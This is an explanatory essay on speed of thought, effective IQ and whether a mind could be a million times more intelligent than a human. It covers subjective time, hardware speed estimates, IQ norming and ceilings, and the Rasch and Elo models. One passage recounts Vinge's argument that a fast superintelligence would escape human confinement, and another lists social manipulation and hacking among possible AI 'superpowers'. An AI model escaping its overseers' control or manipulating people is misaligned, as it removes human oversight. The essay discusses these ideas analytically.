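# Effective IQ and speed of thought: can a mind be a million times more intelligent than a human?

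## What is claimed when a machine is said to think a million times faster or better?

Speed of thought is how quickly a mind gets through a given piece of thinking, while intelligence is, roughly, what it can work out. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly suggested that a machine might think a million times faster than a person, or have a million times a person's intelligence. People often treat the two claims as one, and use a figure for speed to describe intelligence. For example, a MetaFilter thread, *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), quotes a popular essay from the blog Wait But Why, which says that most people first imagine a very smart computer as a human-like thinker running a million times faster, able to figure out in five minutes what would take a human a decade.

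The difference between thinking faster and thinking better matters because speed has a unit and a true zero, so a stopwatch can show that one mind does the same work a million times faster than another. Intelligence has no comparable scale. IQ, the best-known measure, places a person relative to others who took the same test, and it is unclear what multiplying that position by a million would mean. One way to connect speed and intelligence is effective IQ, the IQ of an ordinary-speed person who would do as well as the fast mind on the same tasks by the same deadline. Converting a million-fold speed-up into such a score first requires knowing what the speed-up consists of and where the figure of a million came from.

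### Speed factor and subjective time

The speed factor of one mind relative to another is how many times faster it carries out the same thinking steps, measured by an outside clock. Subjective time is the time a human would need to do the thinking that a mind does, and it equals clock time multiplied by the mind's speed factor relative to a human. "Subjective" doesn't imply experience here, since a machine that feels nothing can still do a year's worth of thinking.

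| Time on an outside clock | Subjective time at 10,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 6.9 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 8-hour working day | 9.1 years | 913 years |

Read the other way, a subjective year takes about 53 minutes at the lower factor and 31.5 seconds at the higher one.

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces a well-known illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, meaning a software copy of a particular human brain. At 10,000 times human speed it would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Both examples agree with the table. Bostrom also describes a faster-than-human observer watching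 a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. That is a little too long, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or about 75 minutes of subjective time at 10,000 times human speed.

Speed factors cover such a wide range that it helps to compare them by their logarithms. The logarithm of a number to a given base is the power to which one must raise the base to get that number, so multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. The logarithm of a million to base 10 is 6, so a million-fold speed-up is six orders of magnitude. The natural logarithm, whose base is e (about 2.718), is 13.8. To base 2 the logarithm is 19.9, so a million-fold speed-up is about twenty doublings. If some result improved by a fixed amount with every doubling of thinking time, that speed-up would bring about twenty of those improvements.

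### Where the million comes from

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the figure of a million to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. Vinge offered the number only as an example, introducing it with the word "say". He called the fast thinker "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, adding that a dog's mind would gain little human insight from running fast.

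A year later, in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1994) argued from the speed of hardware that designers could build minds that think a million times faster than ours. Events in computer chips, Minsky wrote, already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. To such a mind, half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a lifetime. The arithmetic is right, but the argument is questionable because it infers the speed of the whole mind from the speed of its parts.

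Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses the million-fold figure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In his scenario, a fast AI gets hold of molecular machinery about a week after it first becomes able to solve protein folding, and it spends much of that week waiting for couriers. At a million times human speed, a week is 19,500 years of subjective time by his count (19,200 is closer). A development that looks abrupt to people, whose neurons run at 200 hertz (events per second), would therefore be a very long wait for the machine.

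*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one and added that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more. The 2014 book compared neurons at about 200 Hz with processors at about 2 GHz, a ratio of ten million. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports from the same pages that signals between electronic components could travel about two million times faster than signals between neurons. A million is a round number near several of these hardware ratios, and no one has measured it as a speed of thought.

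Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a lower figure of 10,000 times or more, on existing hardware, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, which can flip billions of times a second, with a fast neuron, which fires about a hundred times a second. They suppose that doing the work of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. At a billion flips a second, a transistor could do the work of a million firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

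*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains what the 1,000 covers. It counts only the operations that must happen one after another because each depends on the last; any number of other transistors may be working in parallel. It allows for a spike whose strength varies along its path, but leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares report no scientific consensus on that computation, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand serial steps. They also say they are not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their claim is about what is physically possible, and on that basis they allow for minds millions or even billions of times faster than ours.

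*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes almost the same machine but calculates a speedup of a full million. The machine's clock again runs at billions of cycles a second, and a thought takes about a thousand cycles. A billion divided by a thousand is a million thoughts a second, which is a million times faster than a person only if the person has about one thought a second. Yudkowsky and Soares instead divide by a hundred spikes a second. The hundredfold gap between the two estimates comes entirely from what each counts as one step in a brain. I would not put much weight on either figure until somebody has a better account of that step.

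### Clock speed and speed of thought

A processor's clock is a regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step, and very little thinking happens in one tick. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil worked out how little thinking a language model, an AI that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, does per tick. The model passes its input through its stack of layers to produce each token, a word or piece of a word, and must finish that pass before it can start on the next token.

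Erdil's calculation uses the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2020, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With these and other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or about 6,300 ticks, for any matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, done one after another, so generating a token takes 200 times 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. At that rate the model produces 50 tokens a second, and the clock ticks about 28 million times per token.

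Comparing only the chip's clock speed with a neuron firing at 100 Hz would give this model a speed factor of 14 million. Erdil's calculation is a decisive criticism of that shortcut. It is a weaker criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe circuits that an engineer could build, whereas Erdil describes chips as companies run them. Even the A100 could run the model faster. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum 4.5 microseconds each, it would produce about 1,100 tokens a second, though most of its arithmetic units would be idle.

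Commenters on Erdil's essay disagree about how fast special hardware could run. One, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a model of 175 billion connections could run one to two million times faster than the brain. It would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the A100's successor. Another commenter objected that a single chip with room for a far larger network would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer replied that thousands of small chips with optical links between them could be used instead. He expects nobody to build such a machine, because the same silicon earns more when many slower jobs share it.

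AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* states that halving an emulated mind's speed halves the cost of running it when computation makes up most of that cost. By the same rule, a mind running at a million times human speed costs about as much per second as a million copies running at human speed.

### Speed factors by task

The definition of speed factor applies directly to an emulation, because it takes the same steps as the person. A language model takes different steps, so the nearest substitute is to time the model and a person on the same job at the same quality. One estimate in the discussion of Erdil's essay equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, though the common rule of three-quarters of a word per token would make it nearly 40. A quick typist writes about one word a second, and people speak at very roughly two and a half words a second and read silently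 at four. At 20 words a second, the model's speed factor is about 20 against typing, 8 against conversation and 5 against silent reading.

Those figures are for chips from the early 2020s, and the speedup is proportional to the output rate. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model would write 400 times as fast as the typist and 100 times as fast as a person reads. To write a million times as fast as the typist, it would have to produce 2.5 million tokens a second, or one every 0.4 microseconds. That is less than a tenth of the time the A100 takes for a single multiplication. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which reduces the speedup for someone who only wants the answer.

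Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second, a measure that does not depend on words. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Their opening example is the game Twenty Questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can tell apart about a million things (2^20), so a player who thinks of one of them in a few seconds has handled 20 bits in that time. BrainFacts (2025) reports that typing, competitive Rubik's cube solving and memory contests point to a similar rate. Lasting memory is slower still. Minsky cites a review by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who found that people learn and retain no more than about 2 bits a second.

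Claude Shannon, the mathematician, estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, the model's 20 words a second is around 100 bits a second, which gives it a speed factor of 10 relative to a person's 10 bits a second. A person sped up a million times would reach 10 million bits a second, slightly more than the 8 million that Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives for a high-quality YouTube stream. However, bits are a poor guide to the effort behind a choice. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and picks one of about thirty legal moves has produced about 5 bits.

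The speed factor is very different for other tasks. Computers multiply 32-digit binary numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people, according to the same discussion under Erdil's essay. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong at chess as the world champion Garry Kasparov, but programs on home computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time to match the best humans, which is a speed factor well below one. The factors vary because the tasks take different amounts of computation. A chip has a circuit for multiplication and finishes in a few clock cycles, while a person works through the digits one at a time. A large model needs between 100 billion and a trillion arithmetic operations to produce a token of text, by Erdil's estimate, and the brain also does such work, with billions of neurons in parallel.

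Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By his figures, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, enough to run one of those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. His conclusion goes too far, because nobody can rewire a brain to run a language model, and the model writes a page of prose faster than a person does. But writing speed alone can also overstate a model's advantage, since a model with fewer layers writes faster and worse. A speed factor means little unless the two pieces of work are of the same quality.

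### Three forms of superintelligence, and an IQ of 6,455

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace compares the three on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. She gives no such figure for quality, since it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, let alone by a million.

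Bostrom argues that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have almost no idea what it could do. IQ tests are informative about people because those who do well on them tend to do well at other mental work, but this may not hold for a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise argues that an excellent IQ test result does not justify assuming that a present system has broad ability outside the test. Bostrom prefers to describe an AI by the tasks it can carry out. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists strategy, hacking, social manipulation, technology research, making money and improving the AI's own intelligence. An AI has a "superpower" at one of these tasks only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

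## How is an IQ score made, and what would a score above 200 mean?

Whether an IQ of 6,455 could describe anything depends on how testers turn answers into a score. Early testers compared a child's performance with the average performance at other ages, so a score of 200 meant that a child did as well as an average child twice their age. Modern testers rank people against others of the same age, and there are too few people in the world for anyone to rank as high as 200.

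### Mental age and ratio IQ

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon devised tasks to find the Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. As Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, they based the tests for each age group on what the average child of that age could do. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child performs equally well, so a five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a mental age of ten.

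Lewis Terman, who adapted the tests for American children in 1916, divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. The result is called the ratio IQ, and for this five-year-old it is 10 ÷ 5 × 100 = 200. The score means that the child is five years ahead, but there may be nothing the child can do that an ordinary ten-year-old can't.

Ratio IQ worked badly even for children, because the same rank gave different scores at different ages. According to figures from David Wechsler, the psychologist whose tests later became the most widely used, a child ahead of only about 2% of others the same age would score 76 at six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen.

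The ratio method doesn't work for adults, because their scores stop rising with age. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 American adults who took the WAIS-5, the latest Wechsler test for adults, and scored every age group by the same table. After an adjustment for education, overall performance was highest at ages 20 to 24. Verbal skills peaked at 45 to 54, while processing speed fell steadily from the youngest group onwards. A mental age of 50 or 100 therefore doesn't mean higher overall ability than a mental age in the early twenties. A 40-year-old who performed like an average 80-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 200 despite doing worse than the average 40-year-old.

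An IQ a million times the average would be meaningless even as a ratio IQ, the one version of the score that seems to allow such multiplication. A ten-year-old with that score would have a mental age of ten million years, and there is no average ten-million-year-old to compare the child with. Faster thinking doesn't solve this, because mental age measures how well someone performs, not how long they have spent thinking.

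### From raw score to deviation IQ

In his 1939 test, Wechsler dropped mental age and scored people by how far they were from their age group's average. Modern tests all report this kind of score, called a deviation IQ. To produce it, a publisher first norms the test, which means measuring how a reference sample performs on it. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* (Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary, 2019) describes the usual steps.

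The publisher gives the test to a sample that resembles the population and counts how many people in each age group earn each raw score (the number of points). It then converts a new test-taker's raw score into a rank, such as "higher than 84% of people the same age". Next, it finds the point on a normal curve, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped, that has 84% of the area below it. That point is one standard deviation above the average. The standard deviation measures spread, and on a normal curve about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two. Finally, the publisher sets the average at 100 and adds 15 points for each standard deviation above it, so this person's IQ is 115.

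The same steps appear in Wake Tech's *WISC-V Score Report*, a sample report for the Wechsler test for children. The child's subtest scores add up to 67, which is at the 42nd percentile. On a normal curve, that is 0.2 standard deviations below the average. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the child's IQ is 3 points below the average of 100, or 97.

The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are both conventions. The 15 goes back to Wechsler, who gave a score of 90 to people one "probable error" below average. Half the population falls within one probable error of the average, so his choice makes a standard deviation 14.8 points, close to the 15 that publishers now use. Riot IQ's chief scientist, Russell Warne, points out that an IQ of 0 does not mean no intelligence, so a score of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 70.

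IQ scores follow a bell curve because the scoring method is designed to produce one. Raw scores are often distributed differently, particularly when a test has too few easy or hard questions. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill admitted in 1937 that they could not show intelligence to be normally distributed, since building the scale meant "having to assume the answer in advance". Akbay adds that a test-maker can get many different distributions from the same population by choosing harder or easier questions, and that Wechsler's own results from 1958 leaned towards the low end before he fitted a normal curve to them. Partly on these grounds, Akbay argues that IQ research has been circular. This criticism doesn't undermine the ranking, because someone with more right answers still gets a higher score. But the bell curve is not evidence of how much ability separates one score from the next.

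A deviation IQ also depends on when the publisher tested the reference sample. Raw scores rose during the twentieth century by as much as 30 IQ points on some tests, a trend known as the Flynn effect. On those tests, an average person today would score about 130 against the norms of a century ago.

### How rare each score is

A deviation IQ is calculated from a person's rank, so anyone can convert the score back into a rank. For a score z standard deviations above average, where z is large, the fraction of people who score higher is about e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z√(2π)). Because z is squared, each further standard deviation, or 15 points, cuts this fraction by a larger factor than the last.

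| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10^784 |
| 6,455 | 424 | 1 in 10^38,980 |

For an IQ of 1,000, z is 60 and half its square is 1,800. The number e^(−1,800) is about 10^(−782), and dividing it by 60√(2π), which is about 150, gives about 10^(−784). The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

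The practical limit is much lower, at about 195. If a publisher tested all eight billion people alive, the best performer would score about 195, because that is where one person in eight billion falls on a normal curve. She would get the same score whether she beat the runner-up by one question or by a thousand. Including everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, would raise the top score only to about 201.

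Above that level, every score would mean "ahead of every human", so we could not use a reference sample to distinguish 250 from 1,000. A machine that narrowly beat the best human would rank the same as one that beat her a million times faster. Effective IQ has the same limit, because above about 195 there is no ordinary-speed person to match with the fast mind. Giving a fast mind an effective IQ of 300 would require another rule for extending the scale.

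### Where real tests stop

Most publishers report scores only up to about 160, partly because tests run out of hard questions. Someone who answers everything correctly has hit the test's ceiling, so the score gives only a minimum for their ability. Publishers also have very few high scorers to compare anyone with. The reference sample for the WAIS-5 has 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025). A sample of that size should contain about one person at 149 or above. But testers compare people with their own age group, and Lenhard and colleagues give 100 people per age group as typical. A group of that size should contain about one person at 135 or above, so publishers base higher scores mainly on a curve fitted to the data from all ages.

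*Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provides tables that raise the maximum score on the WISC-V, an IQ test for children, to 210. The tables are for psychologists who work with gifted children, some of whom want scores above the usual limit. On a normal curve, about one child in nine trillion would score 210 or higher. The tables are based on 108 highly gifted children and the test's reference sample of 2,200 children, of whom only 16 reached 150 on any combined score. Under the new tables, the highest full-scale IQ in the gifted group rose from 156 to 162, which is still 48 points below the maximum, although one child reached 180 in verbal comprehension.

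The tables also show that small differences in performance separate very high scores. One WISC-V subtest asks children to complete visual patterns. A child who has just turned six gets a subtest score of 22 for solving 23 of these puzzles and 24 for solving 24. Subtest scores have a standard deviation of 3, so the one extra puzzle raises the subtest score by the equivalent of ten IQ points. Any result from 26 puzzles to the maximum of 32 gets the top score of 28. On another subtest, which asks how two things are alike, a perfect result gets a score of 28 at age six but only 23 at eleven and a half, because older children come closer to getting everything right.

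High scores are rare, and they are less certain than scores near the average, where the error is fairly small. The child in the sample report with an IQ of 97, for example, has a 95% range of 91 to 103. That range covers the ordinary unreliability of a test but not errors in the norms. According to *Continuous Norming Approaches*, a systematic review, a person can appear to gain six IQ points by ageing one month if the publisher has used too few age groups or made them too small.

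Lenhard and colleagues measured this second kind of error by simulating a population whose true abilities they knew. With their own method, the errors were smallest near the average and grew towards both ends. Within two standard deviations of the average, the typical error stayed below 3 IQ points. The methods that most publishers use assume a particular shape for the distribution of raw scores, and these were sometimes off by more than 7.5 points. The researchers left out everyone more than three standard deviations from the average, so the simulation did not measure the error in scores above 145.

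A harder test can raise the limit somewhat. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave children under 13 the SAT, a university entrance test for much older students. All the participants were in the top 1%, and the best fifth were at about the 1-in-10,000 level, which corresponds to an IQ of 156. That fifth later earned doctorates in science and technical subjects at 18 times the rate of the lowest fifth. High scores can clearly be informative at that level, but 156 is far below 1,000.

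### Stephen Hsu and an IQ of 1,000

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who also works on genetics, has argued that a human could have an IQ of about 1,000. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he assumes that about 10,000 gene variants affect intelligence and that their small effects simply add up. No one has inherited the favourable version of every one, but an engineered person could have them all.

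If each version were equally common, inheriting 10,000 variants would be like tossing 10,000 coins. The average person would get 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above average, which is 100 standard deviations. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular article by Hsu in Nautilus, describes this as more than 1,000 IQ points. At 15 points per standard deviation, the person would be 1,500 points above the average of 100, with an IQ of 1,600.

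But Hsu's data suggest that the unfavourable versions are rare, which lowers the answer considerably. In one of his examples, each has a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 30. Removing all 1,000 raises a person's IQ by 33 standard deviations, to 600. Counting both copies of each gene, one from each parent, raises that to about 800. The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu estimated it from a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation of ability, against background noise of 50 to 100, and treats it mainly as a rough upper limit. With a quarter as many variants, the possible gain in standard deviations would halve.

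The assumption that effects add up has better support, at least among existing people. The IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77. Ordinary siblings share about half as much of their variable DNA, and when they grow up apart their IQs correlate at 0.38, as we would expect if the effects add. Hsu also points to animal and plant breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize bred for high oil content differs from maize bred for low oil content by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

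These are good reasons to think that selection can carry a trait far beyond its natural range, but they don't show that the effects of 1,000 changes to a human brain would keep adding up, since family studies cover only the combinations that people already have. Also, the maize figure is the gap between two strains bred in opposite directions, so at least one of them moved much less than 32 standard deviations from the starting point.

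The biologist PZ Myers attacked the idea in Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), complaining that Hsu doesn't know what an IQ of 1,000 means. Myers also argued that 10,000 genes would be half the human genome, and that many of them must do other jobs in the body that Hsu's plan might disrupt. Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) finds many errors in the piece but treats this argument about disruption as its strongest point. Hsu's 10,000 are variants rather than whole genes, so the "half the genome" figure is wrong, but the worry about side effects remains. That worry is less serious if Hsu is right that most of the variants are rare and harmful, because replacing them would give a person the versions most people already carry.

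Myers's complaint about meaning is harder to answer, and Hsu largely concedes it, writing that it is "not at all clear" that scores mean anything in this range. His figure of 1,000 is a tally of gene variants converted into IQ points, not a rank among people, and it assumes that every extra standard deviation of variants adds another 15 points. A normal curve also gives the wrong odds for such a person. In the example with 1,000 unfavourable variants, it puts an IQ of 600 at 1 in 10^243, while the chance of inheriting none of the 10,000 unfavourable versions is 0.9^10,000, or 1 in 10^458.

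Hsu is nonetheless confident that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived, and imagines near-perfect recall, very fast calculation and several trains of thought at once. That is a reasonable guess if the effects keep adding up. But while a farmer can measure exactly what breeding achieved by counting a chicken's eggs, an IQ of 1,000 doesn't correspond to any such count, and we can't tell from it which problems the person could solve or how long it would take them.

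## Is IQ a logarithmic scale, and can one mind be twice as intelligent as another?

A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, because the IQ scale has no true zero. Testers also don't define IQ as a logarithmic scale like the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each extra point means ten times as much shaking, so a small difference in score represents a large ratio. But a widely used model of test performance does contain a logarithm, and it gives an exact meaning to the claim that one person's odds of success are three times, or a million times, another's.

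### Four types of scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) distinguished four types of scale by how freely we can change the numbers without making them less useful.

| Type | Example | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Swap any two |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Use any other numbers in the same order |
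| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true when they are converted to any other equally valid scale. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is still twice as long in feet, but 100°C and 50°C become 212°F and 122°F, which is not a two-to-one ratio. Jensen (2006) gives the true ratio in *Clocking the Mind*, where 100°C is only 1.15 times as hot as 50°C when measured from absolute zero.

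Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because the ratio between two scores depends on the scale. Some tests report T scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, IQs of 140 and 70 become about 77 and 30, and the ratio rises from 2 to 2.6. If publishers had set the average IQ at zero, the two scores would be 40 and −30. Haier (2014) likewise argues in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100.

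Finding a true zero might not produce large ratios either. Stevens thought psychologists could manage without one because human abilities, like everyday temperatures, differ from each other by much less than they differ from zero. A day at 35°C feels much hotter than a day at −10°C, but measured from absolute zero it is only 17% hotter. If intelligence is similar, a genius might have only slightly more of it than the average person.

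### Are IQ points equal steps?

If IQ were an interval scale, the step from 100 to 115 would represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Stevens, however, classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) calls the scores ordinal "at best". But a table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, adapted from Stevens's later work, lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

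As Jensen explains, IQ points are equal steps in ability only if ability follows the normal curve that testers fit to people's ranks. If ability had a long upper tail, as incomes do, the same ranks would fit a scale whose steps grew larger towards the top. Haier calls IQ an interval scale but also writes that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136. If he is right that the two rises differ, the scale is only ordinal.

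Treating the steps between IQ scores as equal is often harmless in practice. Stevens himself defended averaging ordinal scores because it often gives useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting his four scale types govern the design of statistical software. But their objection is about how to analyse data, and choosing statistics less strictly wouldn't give IQ a true zero.

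In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown mental abilities to be quantities. The levels of a quantity can be added as well as ranked. If two equal rods laid end to end match a third, the third is exactly twice as long as either. Michell writes that psychologists can sometimes explain why one problem is harder than another, but no theory explains what would make a problem demand exactly twice the ability. He calls psychometrics pathological because psychometricians assume that abilities are quantities without testing it, and hardly notice that they do. In *Thorndike's Credo*, he traces this assumption to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1918 maxim that whatever exists "exists in some amount and can be measured".

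Michell blames the wish to make psychology look like physics, and the research grants that came with looking scientific. These motives may explain why few people checked the assumption, but they aren't evidence that it is false. Temperature was once in a similar position. Akbay recounts that the first instruments responded to both temperature and air pressure, and that physicists improved the instruments and the theory of heat together. Akbay thinks intelligence testing was circular instead, because it had no such theory to correct it.

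### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that many psychologists regard as the best answer to these doubts. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that predict a person's chance of getting each question right instead of just adding up marks. Rasch gave each person an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale. If P is the person's chance of success, then

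ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Solving for the chance itself gives

P = e^(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
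| 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 13.8 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Suppose Ana's ability is 1.1 units above Ben's. Under the Rasch model, her odds of solving any question on the test are then three times his. On a puzzle that Ben solves half the time, his odds are 1 to 1 and hers are 3 to 1, so she solves it 75% of the time. On a harder puzzle that Ben solves 10% of the time, his odds are 1 to 9 and hers are 3 to 9, so she solves it 25% of the time. Her chance of success is therefore 1.5 times his on the first puzzle and 2.5 times his on the second.

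Raising e to the power of each side turns the subtraction into a division. If A is e^ability and D is e^difficulty, the odds of success are A ÷ D. Ana's A is three times Ben's, so we could call her three times as able. *What is a Ratio Scale?* (Koch, Schulz and colleagues, 1996) notes that Rasch used both forms and switched to the additive one whenever it was convenient. It adds that anyone can convert any interval scale into a scale of ratios like this, and concludes that the distinction has no mathematical importance.

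It still matters for what we can claim. We could raise e to the power of a Celsius temperature and call a warm afternoon thousands of times "hotter" than a cool morning, but we would learn nothing about heat. The "three times" in Ana's case is informative because it is a ratio of odds, which we can estimate by counting her successes and failures. If we squared A, we would call her nine times as able and still make the same predictions.

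### Does a good fit show that ability is a quantity?

Michell accepts that the Rasch model could help to test his question. The relevant theory is conjoint measurement, which describes what must be true of an ordering if two things, here ability and difficulty, combine by addition or subtraction. One requirement is called double cancellation. Suppose Ana does at least as well on puzzle 1 as Ben does on puzzle 2, and Ben does at least as well on puzzle 3 as Cal does on puzzle 1. If we write these as two inequalities, using ability minus difficulty, and add them, Ben's ability and the difficulty of puzzle 1 cancel. The resulting prediction is that Ana must do at least as well on puzzle 3 as Cal does on puzzle 2. This prediction could fail if abilities had only an order.

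Many comparisons can't show whether abilities add, since a more able person will do better on an easier question either way. Michell therefore wants researchers to look at cases where the more able person faces the harder question. He reports that by 2008 researchers had worked out the proper tests only for double cancellation and the next condition in an endless series.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply in *Why psychometrics is not pathological* (2004) that Michell's complaint is largely irrelevant to item response theory. At least one class of these models already has the additive form he asks for, and researchers routinely test the models against data. They grant that no test isolates the assumption that ability is a quantity, but argue that a bad fit would count against the model's assumptions taken together. Michell answers that test-makers usually throw out the questions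 that fit badly, and that with enough effort they can assemble questions that fit almost any model.

Michell also finds a paradox in the role of chance. If we removed every distraction and lucky guess, people would always solve the questions within their ability and never the others. This should improve measurement, but we would learn only the order of people and questions, because every chance of success would be 0% or 100%. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze and loses them when the haze clears.

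Michell is right that a good fit on selected questions is weak evidence that ability is a real quantity. But even if it isn't one, Ana can have three times Ben's odds of answering each question in a test correctly. The paradox does show that these ratios depend partly on luck. The less luck an activity involves, the further apart the odds of two unequal people will be.

### Where IQ behaves like a logarithm

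Testers calculate IQ from a person's rank and a normal curve, so it is not a logarithm by definition. But on a test that fits the Rasch model, Rasch abilities may also follow a roughly normal curve. If they do, IQ rises roughly linearly with Rasch ability, and equal differences in IQ correspond to roughly equal ratios of the odds of answering a question correctly. In that limited sense, IQ is logarithmic, like the Richter scale.

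The size of the ratio depends on how widely people's Rasch abilities vary on the test. If their standard deviation is one unit, 15 IQ points multiply the odds of answering an item correctly by 2.7, and someone with an IQ of 140 has about 106 times the odds of someone with an IQ of 70. If the standard deviation is two units, the same gap makes the odds about 11,300 times as high. A million-fold advantage in odds would take 207 IQ points in the first case and 104 in the second, but neither figure measures speed of thought.

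### A million to one at chess

Chess players already use a scale of this sort. The physicist Arpad Elo designed their rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. It has the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty:

odds = 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. A lead of 2,400 points is six steps of 400, so the odds are 10^6, or a million to one.

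That is roughly the distance from a weak beginner rated 450 to a world champion rated 2,850. A million-fold advantage in odds is therefore well defined, and it already exists between living people. Nobody has checked it by playing a million games. The figure comes from combining smaller rating gaps, which players can test against one another, on the assumption that the gaps add up across the whole range. It also applies only to chess, so it doesn't imply a similar advantage in cooking or law.

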